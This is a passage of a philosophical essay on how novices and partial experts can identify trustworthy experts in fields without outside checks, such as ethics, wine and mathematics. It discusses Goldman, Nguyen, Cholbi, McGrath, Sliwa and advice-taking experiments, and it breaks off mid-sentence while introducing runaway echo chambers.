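# Recognizing experts in fields where no outside check exists

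## What it takes to check an expert from outside

An expert is someone who knows far more about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. Patients, courts and governments usually can't judge the expert advice they rely on, so they have to judge the adviser. In many fields they can do this by looking at results, such as whether bridges stand or patients recover. In ethics, matters of taste and parts of philosophy, there seem to be no results that would show an outsider who judges well. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can tell experts from pretenders in such fields, and some doubt that these fields have experts at all.

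The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. In the best-known modern version, *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice, a person with no skill in the field, who hears two self-described experts contradict each other and must choose between them before he could become an expert himself. Goldman asks whether the novice could have good reasons for trusting one of them more. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too gloomy and examined five kinds of evidence that a novice might collect: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past success.

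### Why past success is the strongest cue

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because most of what an expert says in defence of a view is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true or how well it supports the conclusion. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, although a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at Cologne, gives this cue almost no weight. He argues in *Experts* that a quack may perform as well in debate as a competent expert, and that judging whether the objections were any good takes the expertise the novice lacks.

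Counting heads has a problem that a little probability makes exact. Call the disputed claim H and the first expert X. How far X's endorsement should move the novice depends on this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

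Suppose expert X would endorse a claim H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds of H by 4. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1, so the total stays at 4 however many such disciples there are. A follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing. If Y had worked the matter out separately and were as accurate as X, the two endorsements together would multiply the odds by 16. Y's agreement therefore counts only to the extent that Y would have been less likely to agree if X were wrong, and novices seldom know enough about how experts form their opinions to judge this.

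Credentials have the same weakness, since a degree or licence records that established members of a field approve of a newcomer. Grundmann points out that this is circular, because agreement is good evidence only when it is among experts, so the novice must already know who the experts are. Evidence of bias is easier to get. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence gives a novice reason to discount someone's testimony, but it doesn't help identify an expert, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about cancer drugs.

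That leaves past success, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Someone with no opinions in a field can still judge some of an expert's earlier answers, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Repairs can be checked the same way. In an example from Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, a car that would not start in the morning starts after the mechanic's visit. Its owner needs no mechanical knowledge to count this in the mechanic's favour.

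Luck is a poor explanation for such successes when there are many possible answers. A doctor picks one treatment from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked from indefinitely many possibilities. A few experts verified by their results can also vouch for others, by training pupils or assessing colleagues. Credentials and agreement therefore regain some of their value when they can be traced back to experts verified in this way.

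Both authors admit that the method has a narrow reach. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up the records of two expert witnesses. History, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions, and many predictions in physics come true only inside laboratories, where laypeople could not interpret them. Grundmann concludes that novices should start by trusting science as an institution that selects competent people, drop that trust if they learn of fraud or suppressed competition, and otherwise follow the consensus of its members. This is sensible advice about climate science, but it is less help with a group whose standing is in doubt, since such groups also select and certify experts. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, gives the example of Scientology, which selects and licenses experts.

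### Obvious domains, subtle domains and cognitive islands

The car owner has an outside check, which is a test of someone's judgment whose result a person can read without skill in the field. Nguyen sorts fields by whether they offer one. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed axe-thrower with an axe and a target. An aeronautical engineer is harder to test, because most people can barely follow what the engineer says about a wing. But they can see that planes rarely crash, and this gives them reason to trust aeronautical engineering as a whole, along with its licences and peer review. Both fields are obvious domains, meaning that their experts, individually or collectively, produce some result whose success an average adult can recognise.

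Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is a subtle domain, meaning that a novice has no way to test an expert's skill. An untrained reader can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The difference between obvious and subtle domains is one of degree. For example, checking an accountant's work might take some algebra, which many adults know and some don't.

Laypeople may have reason to trust a subtle domain when another field, which they can test, relies on its results. This idea builds on the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists rate one another. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with his or her own. Indirect calibration relies on the verdicts of others who have already passed that comparison. A novice can use neither method because he or she has no opinions to start from. Nguyen adapts indirect calibration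 to whole fields and starts from visible results instead. Laypeople cannot assess particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors run and that nuclear bombs explode. This gives them a reason to trust nuclear engineers, who rely on particle physics.

The same links can also give outsiders reason to distrust a field. Nguyen invents a discipline of "theoretical Jungian macroeconomics", with university departments and a journal, and supposes that every field drawing on it begins to fail its own tests. An outsider could then reasonably stop trusting the Jungians without having read their work. But a link mainly supports the parts of a field that other fields use. A working reactor is much stronger evidence for the physics used in its design than for physics that no engineer has ever used.

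Some fields appear to have neither a test of expertise that a novice can read nor a link to another field that has one. Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive island, where only experts can evaluate experts. He thinks ethics and aesthetics are the most likely examples. A person without moral sense would not recognise good moral advice, and it is hard to name any field outside the arts that depends on the verdicts of jazz critics. Michael Cholbi's credentials problem, the argument that people who need moral experts cannot identify them, depends on there being no test that novices can read.

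Perfect islands may be rare or may not exist, and Nguyen offers the idea as an extreme case to help think about milder ones. He calls a near-island a "cognitive swamp". High finance before the mortgage bubble collapsed may have been one, since outsiders eventually got a result they could understand, but only years after they needed it. Elijah Millgram, whose work supplied that example, goes further, arguing that every academic discipline is subtle. A university dean approving an appointment in an unfamiliar subject depends on the department's word, and its members often count the candidate's peer-reviewed publications rather than judge the work.

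### Feedback that teaches and feedback that lets outsiders check

Practitioners can use results to learn from their mistakes, and outsiders can use them to check practitioners. Discussions of expertise often treat these two uses as one. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether the feeling was right, and anyone else on the ward can find out too.

Research on skill mostly concerns how experts learn from feedback. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, by Bach, discusses studies in which experts outperform novices in meteorology, livestock judging and chess, where trainees get clear and prompt feedback. In clinical psychiatry, financial advising and long-term political forecasting, trainees generally don't get such feedback, and experts do no better than novices. Psychologists call a learning environment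 kind if people learn the true regularities of their task from its feedback, and wicked if they don't. Critics of philosophy have used these findings against philosophers, and Bach replies that the findings come largely from studies of prediction, which philosophers seldom attempt.

Ambulance work shows that a field can have an outside check without its practitioners learning from it. After a crew hands over a patient, the hospital confirms a diagnosis, and anyone with the records can compare the crew's first guess with it. An analysis of more than 1,000 patients in the German state of Brandenburg found that over 20% of emergency physicians' suspected diagnoses differed from the diagnosis at discharge. The crews often never learn the outcome. Kästner, Lücker and colleagues (2025), in *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback*, surveyed 428 ambulance staff, most of them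 in one north-eastern state. Of the emergency physicians, 57.5% said that they occasionally or frequently learned how treatment had gone after the handover. Among other staff, the figure ranged from 14.3% to 29.2%, depending on grade. Doctors elsewhere can also lack this feedback. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may avoid that doctor afterwards, and then the doctor has no sign of the mistake.

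Conversely, a student of number theory may learn within the hour that a proof has a gap, and may improve quickly under such correction, while a novice in the same room still can't tell whether the student or the person correcting them is right. Correction by insiders also doesn't guarantee that anyone is learning the truth. Grundmann observes that astrologers, phrenologists and alchemists all taught successfully, in the sense that their pupils could apply the doctrine to new cases and went on to teach it themselves.

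### Three reasons an outside check may be missing

A field can lack an outside check because there is no truth in it to find. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce report in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that some philosophers hold this view about morality. They distinguish it from the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid that nobody is better placed than anyone else to know moral truths, which would leave the novice with no expert to look for. In other cases a truth exists but nobody can check it. There may be a fact about whether a war would have broken out if a minister had resigned a week earlier, but no historian can rerun that week. In still other cases, such as a proof in number theory, insiders can check the answer but outsiders cannot.

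These three situations can look identical to a novice. People often say that the average drinker cannot tell fine wine from cheap. This could be because wine appreciation as a whole is rubbish, as Nguyen notes some people conclude, or because only trained tasters can detect the difference. Which explanation is correct matters in practice, because a better method of finding experts is useful only where some people judge better than others.

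The table places five fields by these distinctions. The placements are provisional, and those for wine and ethics are especially open to dispute.

| Field | Outside check | Feedback that teaches practitioners | Obstacle for a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes, within days | Fast and plentiful | None of the three |
| Pure mathematics | Rarely direct; engineering and physics rely on some results | Strong, from other mathematicians | Only insiders can check |
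| Wine judging | For origin, yes; for quality, none evident | Mostly other tasters' opinions | No truth about quality, or only insiders can check it |
| Ethics | None that people agree on | Argument and criticism, of disputed value | No truth, or only insiders can check it |
| Long-term AI strategy | Not before the outcome | Some on short-term predictions, little on the long term | A truth exists, but nobody can check it in time |

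Weather forecasting is the clearest case of an obvious domain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts continually monitors its accuracy and publishes the scores. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes a growing lead over other global centres in one class of forecast. Open scoring also lets a newcomer prove itself without an established reputation. Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* covers a young company, WindBorne Systems, whose five-day forecasts are reportedly as accurate as the one-day forecasts of leading physics models. People can compare the company's forecasts with the weather without understanding its methods.

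Wine judging involves two tasks, identifying a wine and judging its quality. Anyone who can read the label can check whether a taster has named the right vineyard and year, but the label doesn't show whether the wine is excellent. Ethical judgments are even harder to check because people dispute what success would be. Bina and colleagues argue that track records, qualifications, reputation and consensus all depend on some agreement about how to measure a judge's reliability, and in ethics that agreement is missing. Communities have at various times treated priests, shamans, philosophers, elderly people and charismatic leaders as moral experts.

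Long-term AI strategy means advice on what governments, companies and researchers should do now so that the development of AI goes well over decades. The most similar field that psychologists have studied is long-term political forecasting, where experts have generally done no better than novices. Strategic advice is harder to check than a forecast because, even after the outcome is known, people see only what followed from the course they took. An adviser whose plan they rejected can always maintain that it would have worked.

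## The case that novices cannot find moral experts

Hospital staff who face a moral dilemma can call for an ethics consultation, much as they would call a cardiologist about an abnormal heart rhythm. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert ask what qualifies anyone to give such advice. Some philosophers think that the people who need the advice cannot tell who is qualified to give it. These philosophers can accept that moral experts exist. A hospital committee might include one, but on their view the staff who consult it could not know which member that was.

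### Cholbi's credentials problem

Michael Cholbi published the most direct version of the argument in 2007. As Nguyen quotes him, a moral expert is someone who "very reliably, though not necessarily infallibly, provides correct moral ...". The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. To identify a moral expert, a person must be able to tell that an adviser reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. Ethics has no outside check, so no test that a novice can read shows whether moral advice is correct.
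3. Without such a test, it takes moral expertise to tell whether advice on a hard case is correct.
4. So only moral experts can identify moral experts.
5. Moral experts do not need other moral experts.
6. So nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

Ethics differs from car repair at step 2. A driver can tell that a repair worked because the engine starts again. Someone with poor moral judgment who receives good moral advice has no such sign that it is good, and has to rely on that same poor judgment to recognise it.

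Nguyen finds a gap at step 3, because outsiders might still have reason to trust ethics if some testable field relied on its results. Cholbi does not discuss this possibility, so Nguyen adds a premise that no such field exists. The premise is plausible for the obvious candidates, such as medicine. A hospital relies on its ethics committee, but its recovery rates, which show how well treatments work, are little evidence about whether the committee was right to let a patient refuse one.

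Cholbi also considers requiring that a moral expert be motivated to follow her own advice. This would give a novice something to observe, such as whether an advocate of vegetarianism eats meat, but fanatics often live by their principles too.

Step 5 is Cholbi's premise that "Experts don't need the expertise of other experts." Without it, the argument shows only that complete novices cannot find moral experts. Nguyen rejects the premise because it treats expertise as all or nothing.

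### Why an adviser's reasons do not help

Cholbi argues that novices cannot identify moral experts by asking advisers for their reasons, because pretenders have reasons too and it takes moral expertise to tell good moral reasons from bad ones.

Suppose a woman must decide whether to tell her father, who has dementia, that his wife has died. One adviser says that he has a right to the truth. Another says that he will forget and ask again, and will grieve each time he is told. The daughter understands both reasons, whereas a novice usually can't follow the reasons in a dispute between physicists. She may also know every relevant fact about her father's illness. But she doesn't know how much weight each reason deserves, which is what she wanted the advisers to tell her.

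A novice can catch an adviser in a factual mistake or a contradiction, but a bad moral view can survive both tests. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses the philosopher David Killoren's claim that many defenders of slavery knew the same facts as its opponents and held logically consistent views. Sherman objects that Killoren ignores the widespread false beliefs about race that helped support slavery, and that people today have information that most defenders of slavery lacked. His objection is important, but it would have been of limited help to a novice of the time, who would probably have held those false beliefs too.

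General signs of intelligence are no substitute. Nguyen cites Julia Driver's observation that an air of intelligence is a poor guide to moral expertise.

### McGrath's missing eye exam

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2008 that our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions don't amount to knowledge because they fail a standard she borrowed from Henry Sidgwick. A belief fails this standard if it conflicts with another person's judgment and the believer has no more reason to suspect the other person of error than to suspect himself.

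Public controversy alone does not undermine a belief. Many people reject evolution, but those who accept it can point to a near-consensus among the relevant experts. To defend a disputed moral belief in the same way, people would have to know who the moral experts are, and McGrath thinks that at present they don't. She writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam" for moral vision.

McGrath looks for a check on moral judgment that is "not itself subject to significant controversy" and finds none. An eye exam is such a check for eyesight: if two people disagree about what a distant sign says, it can show which of them sees better, and both will accept the result because anyone can walk up to the chart and read the letters. Even after long study, moral philosophers still disagree. In her interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath compares two of them, Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard,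 with a weather app, which anyone can test by going outside. Singer is a utilitarian who holds that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, while Korsgaard works in the tradition of Kant and reaches different answers. People have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable.

Cholbi asks whether one person who needs advice could have good grounds for trusting an adviser. McGrath asks for much more, a test that all parties to a dispute would accept, which Nguyen calls a public license. A man who has watched a friend handle family quarrels well for twenty years may have excellent grounds for trusting her, but they will not persuade a relative who thinks she handled those quarrels badly. Nguyen's example is the American debate over health care, which conservatives and liberals cannot settle by turning to moral experts because each side would choose different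 ones. Even agreeing on who is qualified may not be enough, since libertarians and progressives may accept the same people as economists and still trust different ones.

So McGrath's argument could succeed even if Cholbi's failed. An individual can choose an adviser without justifying the choice publicly, but a legislature or hospital may have to justify its choice to people who disagree with it.

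McGrath's position is less absolute than the eye exam suggests. She told Pierson and Gibert that people can get some evidence about who judges better, and that experts might become easier to find if moral theorists had a breakthrough and came to agree. But moral theorists teach and appoint one another, so their agreement might not be independent enough to provide much evidence of expertise.

McGrath also agrees with the philosopher Nathan King that abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed than their opponents to judge slavery, because money from the slave trade was likely to distort the opponents' moral judgment. Abolitionists did not need to test anyone's moral judgment to see this, since financial interests distort judgment in many other fields. McGrath responds by asking whether any current moral controversy is so clear. She also believes that moral questions have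 correct answers, although *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) treats the doubts about moral experts as a difficulty for people who believe this.

### Goldman's five cues applied to morality

Nguyen and McGrath both look mainly for a counterpart to a track record. Each of Goldman's other cues also has problems when a novice applies it to morality.

A novice can see who replies to objections in an argument, but judging the replies requires weighing moral reasons, which the daughter in the earlier example could not do.

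Sherman uses a 2014 Gallup poll to work out how his moral views would change if he gave every American's opinion equal weight. He would have to more or less suspend judgment on abortion and physician-assisted suicide. He tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong, because a large majority said so. A novice could avoid this result by counting only experts' opinions, but would have to know who the experts were.

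A doctorate in moral philosophy is good evidence that someone knows the arguments, but much weaker evidence that they reach the right conclusions, since people with equally good credentials defend incompatible ones. Singer and Korsgaard, for example, are both eminent, so a novice can't use eminence to choose between their views.

**Bias** is the most useful of the five, as the abolitionists' case shows. McGrath cites Montaigne's advice to consult a passing stranger about a quarrel, because people with a personal stake find it hard to judge well. But the stranger may have poor judgment. The dispute can also be partly about what counts as bias. Most people think parents owe more to their own children than to children far away, but a strict utilitarian may call that a prejudice.

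Novices cannot check a moral adviser's past success against events, because no event will ever settle a judgment about euthanasia the way an eclipse settles an astronomer's prediction. If public opinion moves towards an adviser's view over thirty years, that shows only that the adviser was ahead of public opinion. Some philosophers propose judging advisers by how people's lives go after they follow the advice, which would provide a kind of track record if it worked.

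None of the five, then, lets a novice pick out a moral expert. Many committees give moral advice, but much of their work doesn't require anyone to verify their moral insight. McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference, where one person trusts another's moral judgment as such, from impure deference, where the other person simply has more information. A student who accepts a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did. An ethics committee can similarly bring relevant facts, time to think and freedom from any stake in the case, and a doctor can confirm that it has these advantages. They are good reasons to consult a committee, but they don't justify treating its verdict on a contested question of value like a cardiologist's diagnosis.

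### Why contested science raises the same problem

Pessimists about moral experts usually think novices are better off in science than in ethics. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's cues for identifying experts also fail in science when a dispute persists. He accepts that the cues are appropriate and that people use them, but argues that novices who are truly at a loss cannot use them to resolve their doubt, because applying them reliably takes expertise.

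Novices can easily learn of the scientific consensus on climate change because the media report it widely, but its opponents call it groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know whether climate scientists depend on one another too much. All scientists depend heavily on one another. They rely on co-authors whose work they could not repeat, and they ignore lines of research that their colleagues have abandoned. The right amount of deference differs from field to field, and only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members defer too much.

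Levy finds similar problems with the other cues. Lasting disputes have credentialed people on both sides. For example, Frederick Seitz, who lent his name to industry-backed campaigns of doubt, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side can also point to evidence of bias in the other, because many climate scientists depend on research grants.

Even a track record can be hard for a novice to read. A driver whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the car needed them. Experts themselves still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the recession, and another attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries to it, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. The dispute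 mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts disagreed about how much harm lockdowns would do by slowing the economy.

Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. Philosophers generally regard such judgments as unreliable. If a virologist should not settle a question in economics, Levy argues, a person with no expertise at all is in an even worse position to do so. He concludes that cues such as credentials and consensus can only extend trust a person already has. People will use them to find more sources that are as sound, or as unsound, as the institutions they already trust.

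If Levy is right, a field can lose its outside check. Climate science makes predictions that succeed or fail in public, but a well-funded opponent can dispute the records, making it hard for a novice to tell which predictions came true. The argument is weaker where nobody is trying to confuse the audience, and Levy grants that a driver can often choose sensibly between two mechanics. He also shows more clearly that the cues fail to settle lasting disputes than that they provide no evidence in them. Still, his cases weaken the contrast between ethics and science, because novices struggle in ethics partly for the same reason they struggle in any subject where apparent experts keep disagreeing.

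### Sliwa's reply and what it concedes

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that taking someone's word on a moral question is no more problematic than taking it on any other. She begins with a test that she attributes to McGrath, in which people identify experts by asking them controversial questions and checking the answers. Sliwa says no kind of expert could be identified this way. A patient who wanted advice about headache pills would have to ask the doctor about a cure for cancer, and nobody could check the answer.

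Sliwa's main reply is that the lack of an independent check is no reason to prefer one's own moral judgment to a friend's, because without one a person can't confirm that either is reliable. She adds that demanding such a check would rule out testimony that everyone accepts. People cannot assess a witness's eyesight without relying on their own senses, or a mathematician's reasoning without relying on their own reasoning or that of someone they trust. She thinks it is enough to have reason to believe that an adviser is reliable on the question at hand. That reason may come from having seen the adviser judge well before, or from a trusted friend's recommendation.

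This is a good answer to anyone who says adults should work out moral questions for themselves because they cannot check their advisers. It is a weaker answer to McGrath. If people can check neither their own moral judgment nor anyone else's, they could conclude that they should trust both or that they should be less sure of both, and her argument about contested beliefs points towards being less sure.

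The comparison with eyesight also leaves out McGrath's request for a check whose result people on both sides of a disagreement accept. An eye exam meets that request, even though it relies on human senses and so is not independent in the sense that Sliwa criticises. Sliwa shows that a check need not be independent of all human judgment, but she doesn't show that ethics has a check that opponents would accept.

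Sliwa also concedes that testimony fails on controversial questions. In one of her examples, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a normally reliable friend says so. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about this, and if Eleanor had asked a different friend, she might have reached the opposite belief. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a possible Monet whose authenticity experts dispute. The owner can't simply pick one expert to believe. Sliwa says the problem comes from controversy and not from morality in particular, which fits well with Levy's cases. It is still a large concession, because people have most reason to want an expert when a question is disputed.

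The reply works best for everyday problems, such as whether it is fair to ask the richer of two families to pay more towards a wedding. For people with very poor moral judgment, such as a man who cannot decide whether to ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, Sliwa's advice is to phone someone and ask. Such a man is like a person with severe colour blindness, who can rely on almost anyone's judgment of colour because almost anyone sees colour better. He doesn't have to identify an expert, so Cholbi's argument doesn't stop him from getting good advice. But this works only where most people are right. In a society that accepted slavery, a man who asked his neighbours whether he could own slaves might have heard the wrong answer from nearly everyone he thought worth asking.

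## The case that people with some competence can find better judges

Most people who ask for moral advice have fairly good judgment and want help with something beyond it. Nguyen's reply to Cholbi concerns these partial experts, who have some skill in a field but could still gain from a better judge's advice. He accepts that a complete novice cannot find an expert on a cognitive island, a field where it takes skill to recognise skill in others. But he thinks partial experts can find people who judge better than they do. The danger is that people with badly mistaken judgment will use the same method and find advisers who make their judgment worse.

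### Why partial experts can use advice

Cholbi's credentials problem depends on the premise that experts have no use for other experts. Nguyen offers himself as a counterexample. He is well trained in music and often asks other trained musicians which albums to buy or who teaches singing best. If music is a cognitive island and Cholbi is right, these conversations are useless to him, which is hard to believe.

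He adds three moral cases. In one, he and his friend Samantha nearly always agree after thinking a question through, but she takes moments and he can take a month. He has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, so he follows her advice to give the student another chance. He is skilled enough to know that her judgment is good, and he still benefits from it because he has no time to work out the answer himself.

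In another case, adapted from the philosopher Karen Jones, a man judges well in general but keeps misjudging what is racially offensive. His friend Jed has shown good sense on matters that both of them can assess. When Jed says that a planned Day of the Dead costume is insensitive, the man can't see why, but he trusts Jed and wears a different costume. This works only if people who judge well in one part of morality tend to judge well in others. Nguyen thinks the plausibility of the case suggests that they do, but that is weak evidence, and a slaveholder could be honest and generous with his neighbours yet see nothing wrong with slavery.

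In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) defends a more cautious version of the same inference, limited to a single virtue. Anyone who understands kindness knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street, and can notice who more reliably does such things than other people do. He argues that harder questions about kindness depend on the same considerations, so it is reasonable to trust that person on them too. Sreenivasan leaves open whether there is a good way to find experts in morality as a whole. The hardest dilemmas often set one virtue against another. An expert in kindness could tell the daughter of the man with dementia which answer would be kinder, but not whether kindness should outweigh honesty.

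In the last of the three cases, a man feels hurt by something his spouse said and wonders whether he is being oversensitive. His friend Jenny thinks the remark was malicious, and he decides to raise it that evening. Her opinion made him surer of what he already suspected, so he hasn't deferred to her. Nguyen thinks people especially need this kind of help in judging their own conduct, which most of them see poorly. Someone with perceptive and outspoken friends can take their silence as mild evidence that he has done nothing terrible lately.

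Few people think of themselves as complete novices in morality, but many would say they know nothing about music or macroeconomics. If either field is a cognitive island, Cholbi's argument is stronger there than in ethics, the subject he wrote it for.

### How to rate someone above oneself

In all three cases, one person trusts another largely because they have agreed before. This leads to what Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If I rate advisers by how often they agree with me, I could recognise an equal, but it is hard to see how I could rate anyone above myself. I learn nothing new when an adviser shares my opinion, and I count it as her mistake when she rejects it.

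His answer is that people can also look at how an agreement came about. He gives three more examples:

- **The challenger.** An academic adviser, Scott, keeps objecting to his student's considered views. The student usually ends up thinking that Scott's arguments are better and changes his mind.
- **The explainer.** Judith shares her friend's moral intuitions but can explain, far better than he can, why they shift between similar cases.
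- **The sensitive friend.** Xiu points out details in a painting that her companion had missed, and once he has seen them he understands the work differently.

Two people may settle each of their disagreements, with the better arguments, explanations or observations repeatedly coming from the same side. A person can notice this even if he couldn't have come up with them himself, much as a weak chess player can see why a move was strong after a stronger player has made it.

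The philosopher Jennifer Lackey relies on similar signs in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She argues that people should treat experts as advisers whose word is one piece of evidence, and never as authorities whose word replaces their own reasons. An adviser has to explain and answer questions, which gives the listener more to assess than a bare verdict would. The listener can tell which of two ethics consultants makes the issues clearer, even if they can't tell which is more often right.

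Clear explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. Cult recruits may also find that the leader keeps defeating their arguments and puts into words what they had always felt. Nguyen admits this, and says that utterly selfish people may find their views expressed with convincing clarity in Ayn Rand's novels. The signs help people who can usually tell a good argument from a bad one.

### What agreement shows when nobody can check the answers

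How much competence the method needs can be made exact with an illustration that uses invented figures. Suppose a field consists of yes-or-no questions and people make their mistakes independently. A chooser who is right with probability p will agree with an adviser who is right with probability q whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens at the rate

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table shows how often three choosers would agree with a good adviser, who is right 90% of the time, and a bad one, who is right 30% of the time.

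| How often the chooser is right | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser | Adviser the chooser prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 42% | The good one |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 40% | 42% | 54% | The bad one |

A chooser who is right half the time is in the position of Cholbi's novice, because he agrees with everyone equally often and so learns nothing from agreement. A chooser who is right 70% of the time can pick out the good adviser by comparing advisers' answers with his own, without ever learning a correct answer. If he is right only 40% of the time, he will pick the bad adviser using the same method with equal care.

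Agreement alone can show that someone is a better judge, which the agreement problem seemed to rule out. A chooser who is right 70% of the time would agree with an equally good adviser only 58% of the time, so an agreement rate of 66% is a sign of a better adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that people who treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy underestimate good advisers unless their own answers are always right. For example, the chooser who is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect adviser only 70% of the time.

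To correct for this, choosers have to know how accurate they are, and on a cognitive island they can assess that only with their own judgment. If the chooser who is right 40% of the time believed he was right 70% of the time, he would conclude from the same agreement rates that the good adviser was right 30% of the time and the bad one 60%.

The method also needs many questions when the chooser is only slightly better than chance. A chooser who is right 70% of the time would need to compare answers on roughly 30 questions to have a 95% chance of ranking the good adviser higher. One who is right 55% of the time would need about 500, which is more moral dilemmas than most friends ever discuss.

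Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can do something like this. They showed 46 participants two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which box held more, adjusting the difficulty so that each person was right about 70% of the time. One of four virtual advisers then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

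Overall, participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and followed them more, and the researchers found no reliable difference between participants with feedback and those without. In a separate analysis of participants without feedback, the effect on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but these participants did follow accurate advisers more. A later experiment with the same kind of task, in Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, shows how small the difference in agreement was. Someone who is right 71% of the time agrees with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62.6% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54.2%.

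These results, from a task where participants could not check each answer, support Nguyen's claim that partial experts can find better judges. But unlike people judging moral questions, all the participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment saw their overall score after each block of questions, so they knew they were doing better than chance.

### When advisers share the chooser's mistakes

Even a competent chooser can prefer the worse adviser if the two tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they had the same teachers or read the same newspapers. In the illustration, an adviser who made exactly the same mistakes as the chooser who is right 70% of the time would agree with him on everything. This adviser would add nothing to the chooser's own judgment, but would look far better than the good adviser, who agrees with him 66% of the time.

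A second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, with another 46 people, created this situation. Participants answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Two of the advisers supported them equally often when they were right. One of these advisers corrected most of their mistakes, so he was right 80% of the time but agreed with them only 60% of the time. The other endorsed most of their mistakes, so he was right 60% of the time and agreed with them 80% of the time. Participants without feedback rated advisers by agreement, and accuracy had no reliable effect on their ratings. Accuracy did have some effect on whose advice they followed, but less than agreement did.

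The researchers suggest that people consider how sure they were of their own answers as well as how often an adviser agrees with them, so an adviser who contradicts a confident answer loses more trust than one who contradicts a guess. This is sensible if people are more often right when they feel sure and the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs. A third experiment used advisers who were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already sure, although his lead over one of the other two was not statistically significant. With feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were unsure, and who therefore told them more that they didn't already think they knew.

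Shared mistakes are probably common in ethics, since people usually take moral advice from family and friends who grew up with similar beliefs. The challenger is better protected against this problem than the others are, because Scott earns the student's trust by first disagreeing with him. An adviser who only repeated the student's mistakes could never earn his trust that way.

### Why there is no public license

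Nguyen thinks that partial experts on cognitive islands can find advisers for themselves but have no way to create a public license, the kind of test McGrath wanted. Their reasons for trusting an adviser depend on judgments that the other side in a dispute rejects.

In the illustration, one chooser is right 70% of the time and the other 40%. Both have honestly compared their answers with those of the same two advisers, and each can show the other his figures, but they still recommend different advisers. They can't settle the matter by pointing to the correct answers, because they disagree about what those are. The challenger doesn't help either, because Scott's student can report that Scott's arguments changed his mind, but an opponent who finds the arguments poor will think less of the student.

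People with similar moral views can agree among themselves on a license for moral experts, as a church does when it ordains ministers. Sreenivasan's method may work for a somewhat wider group, because people who disagree about abortion can still agree that someone is kind. But it works only among people who share roughly the same idea of kindness, and they could accept that a woman is kind without accepting her view of abortion.

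### How bad judgment reinforces itself

The chooser who prefers the bad adviser may then get worse. Suppose he learns from that adviser until he too is right only 30% of the time. If he then meets two new advisers, one good and one bad, with mistakes independent of his own, he will agree with the good one 34% of the time and the bad one 58%. The gap in favour of bad advice has doubled, from 12 percentage points to 24. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and says that people are at risk of it when three conditions hold:

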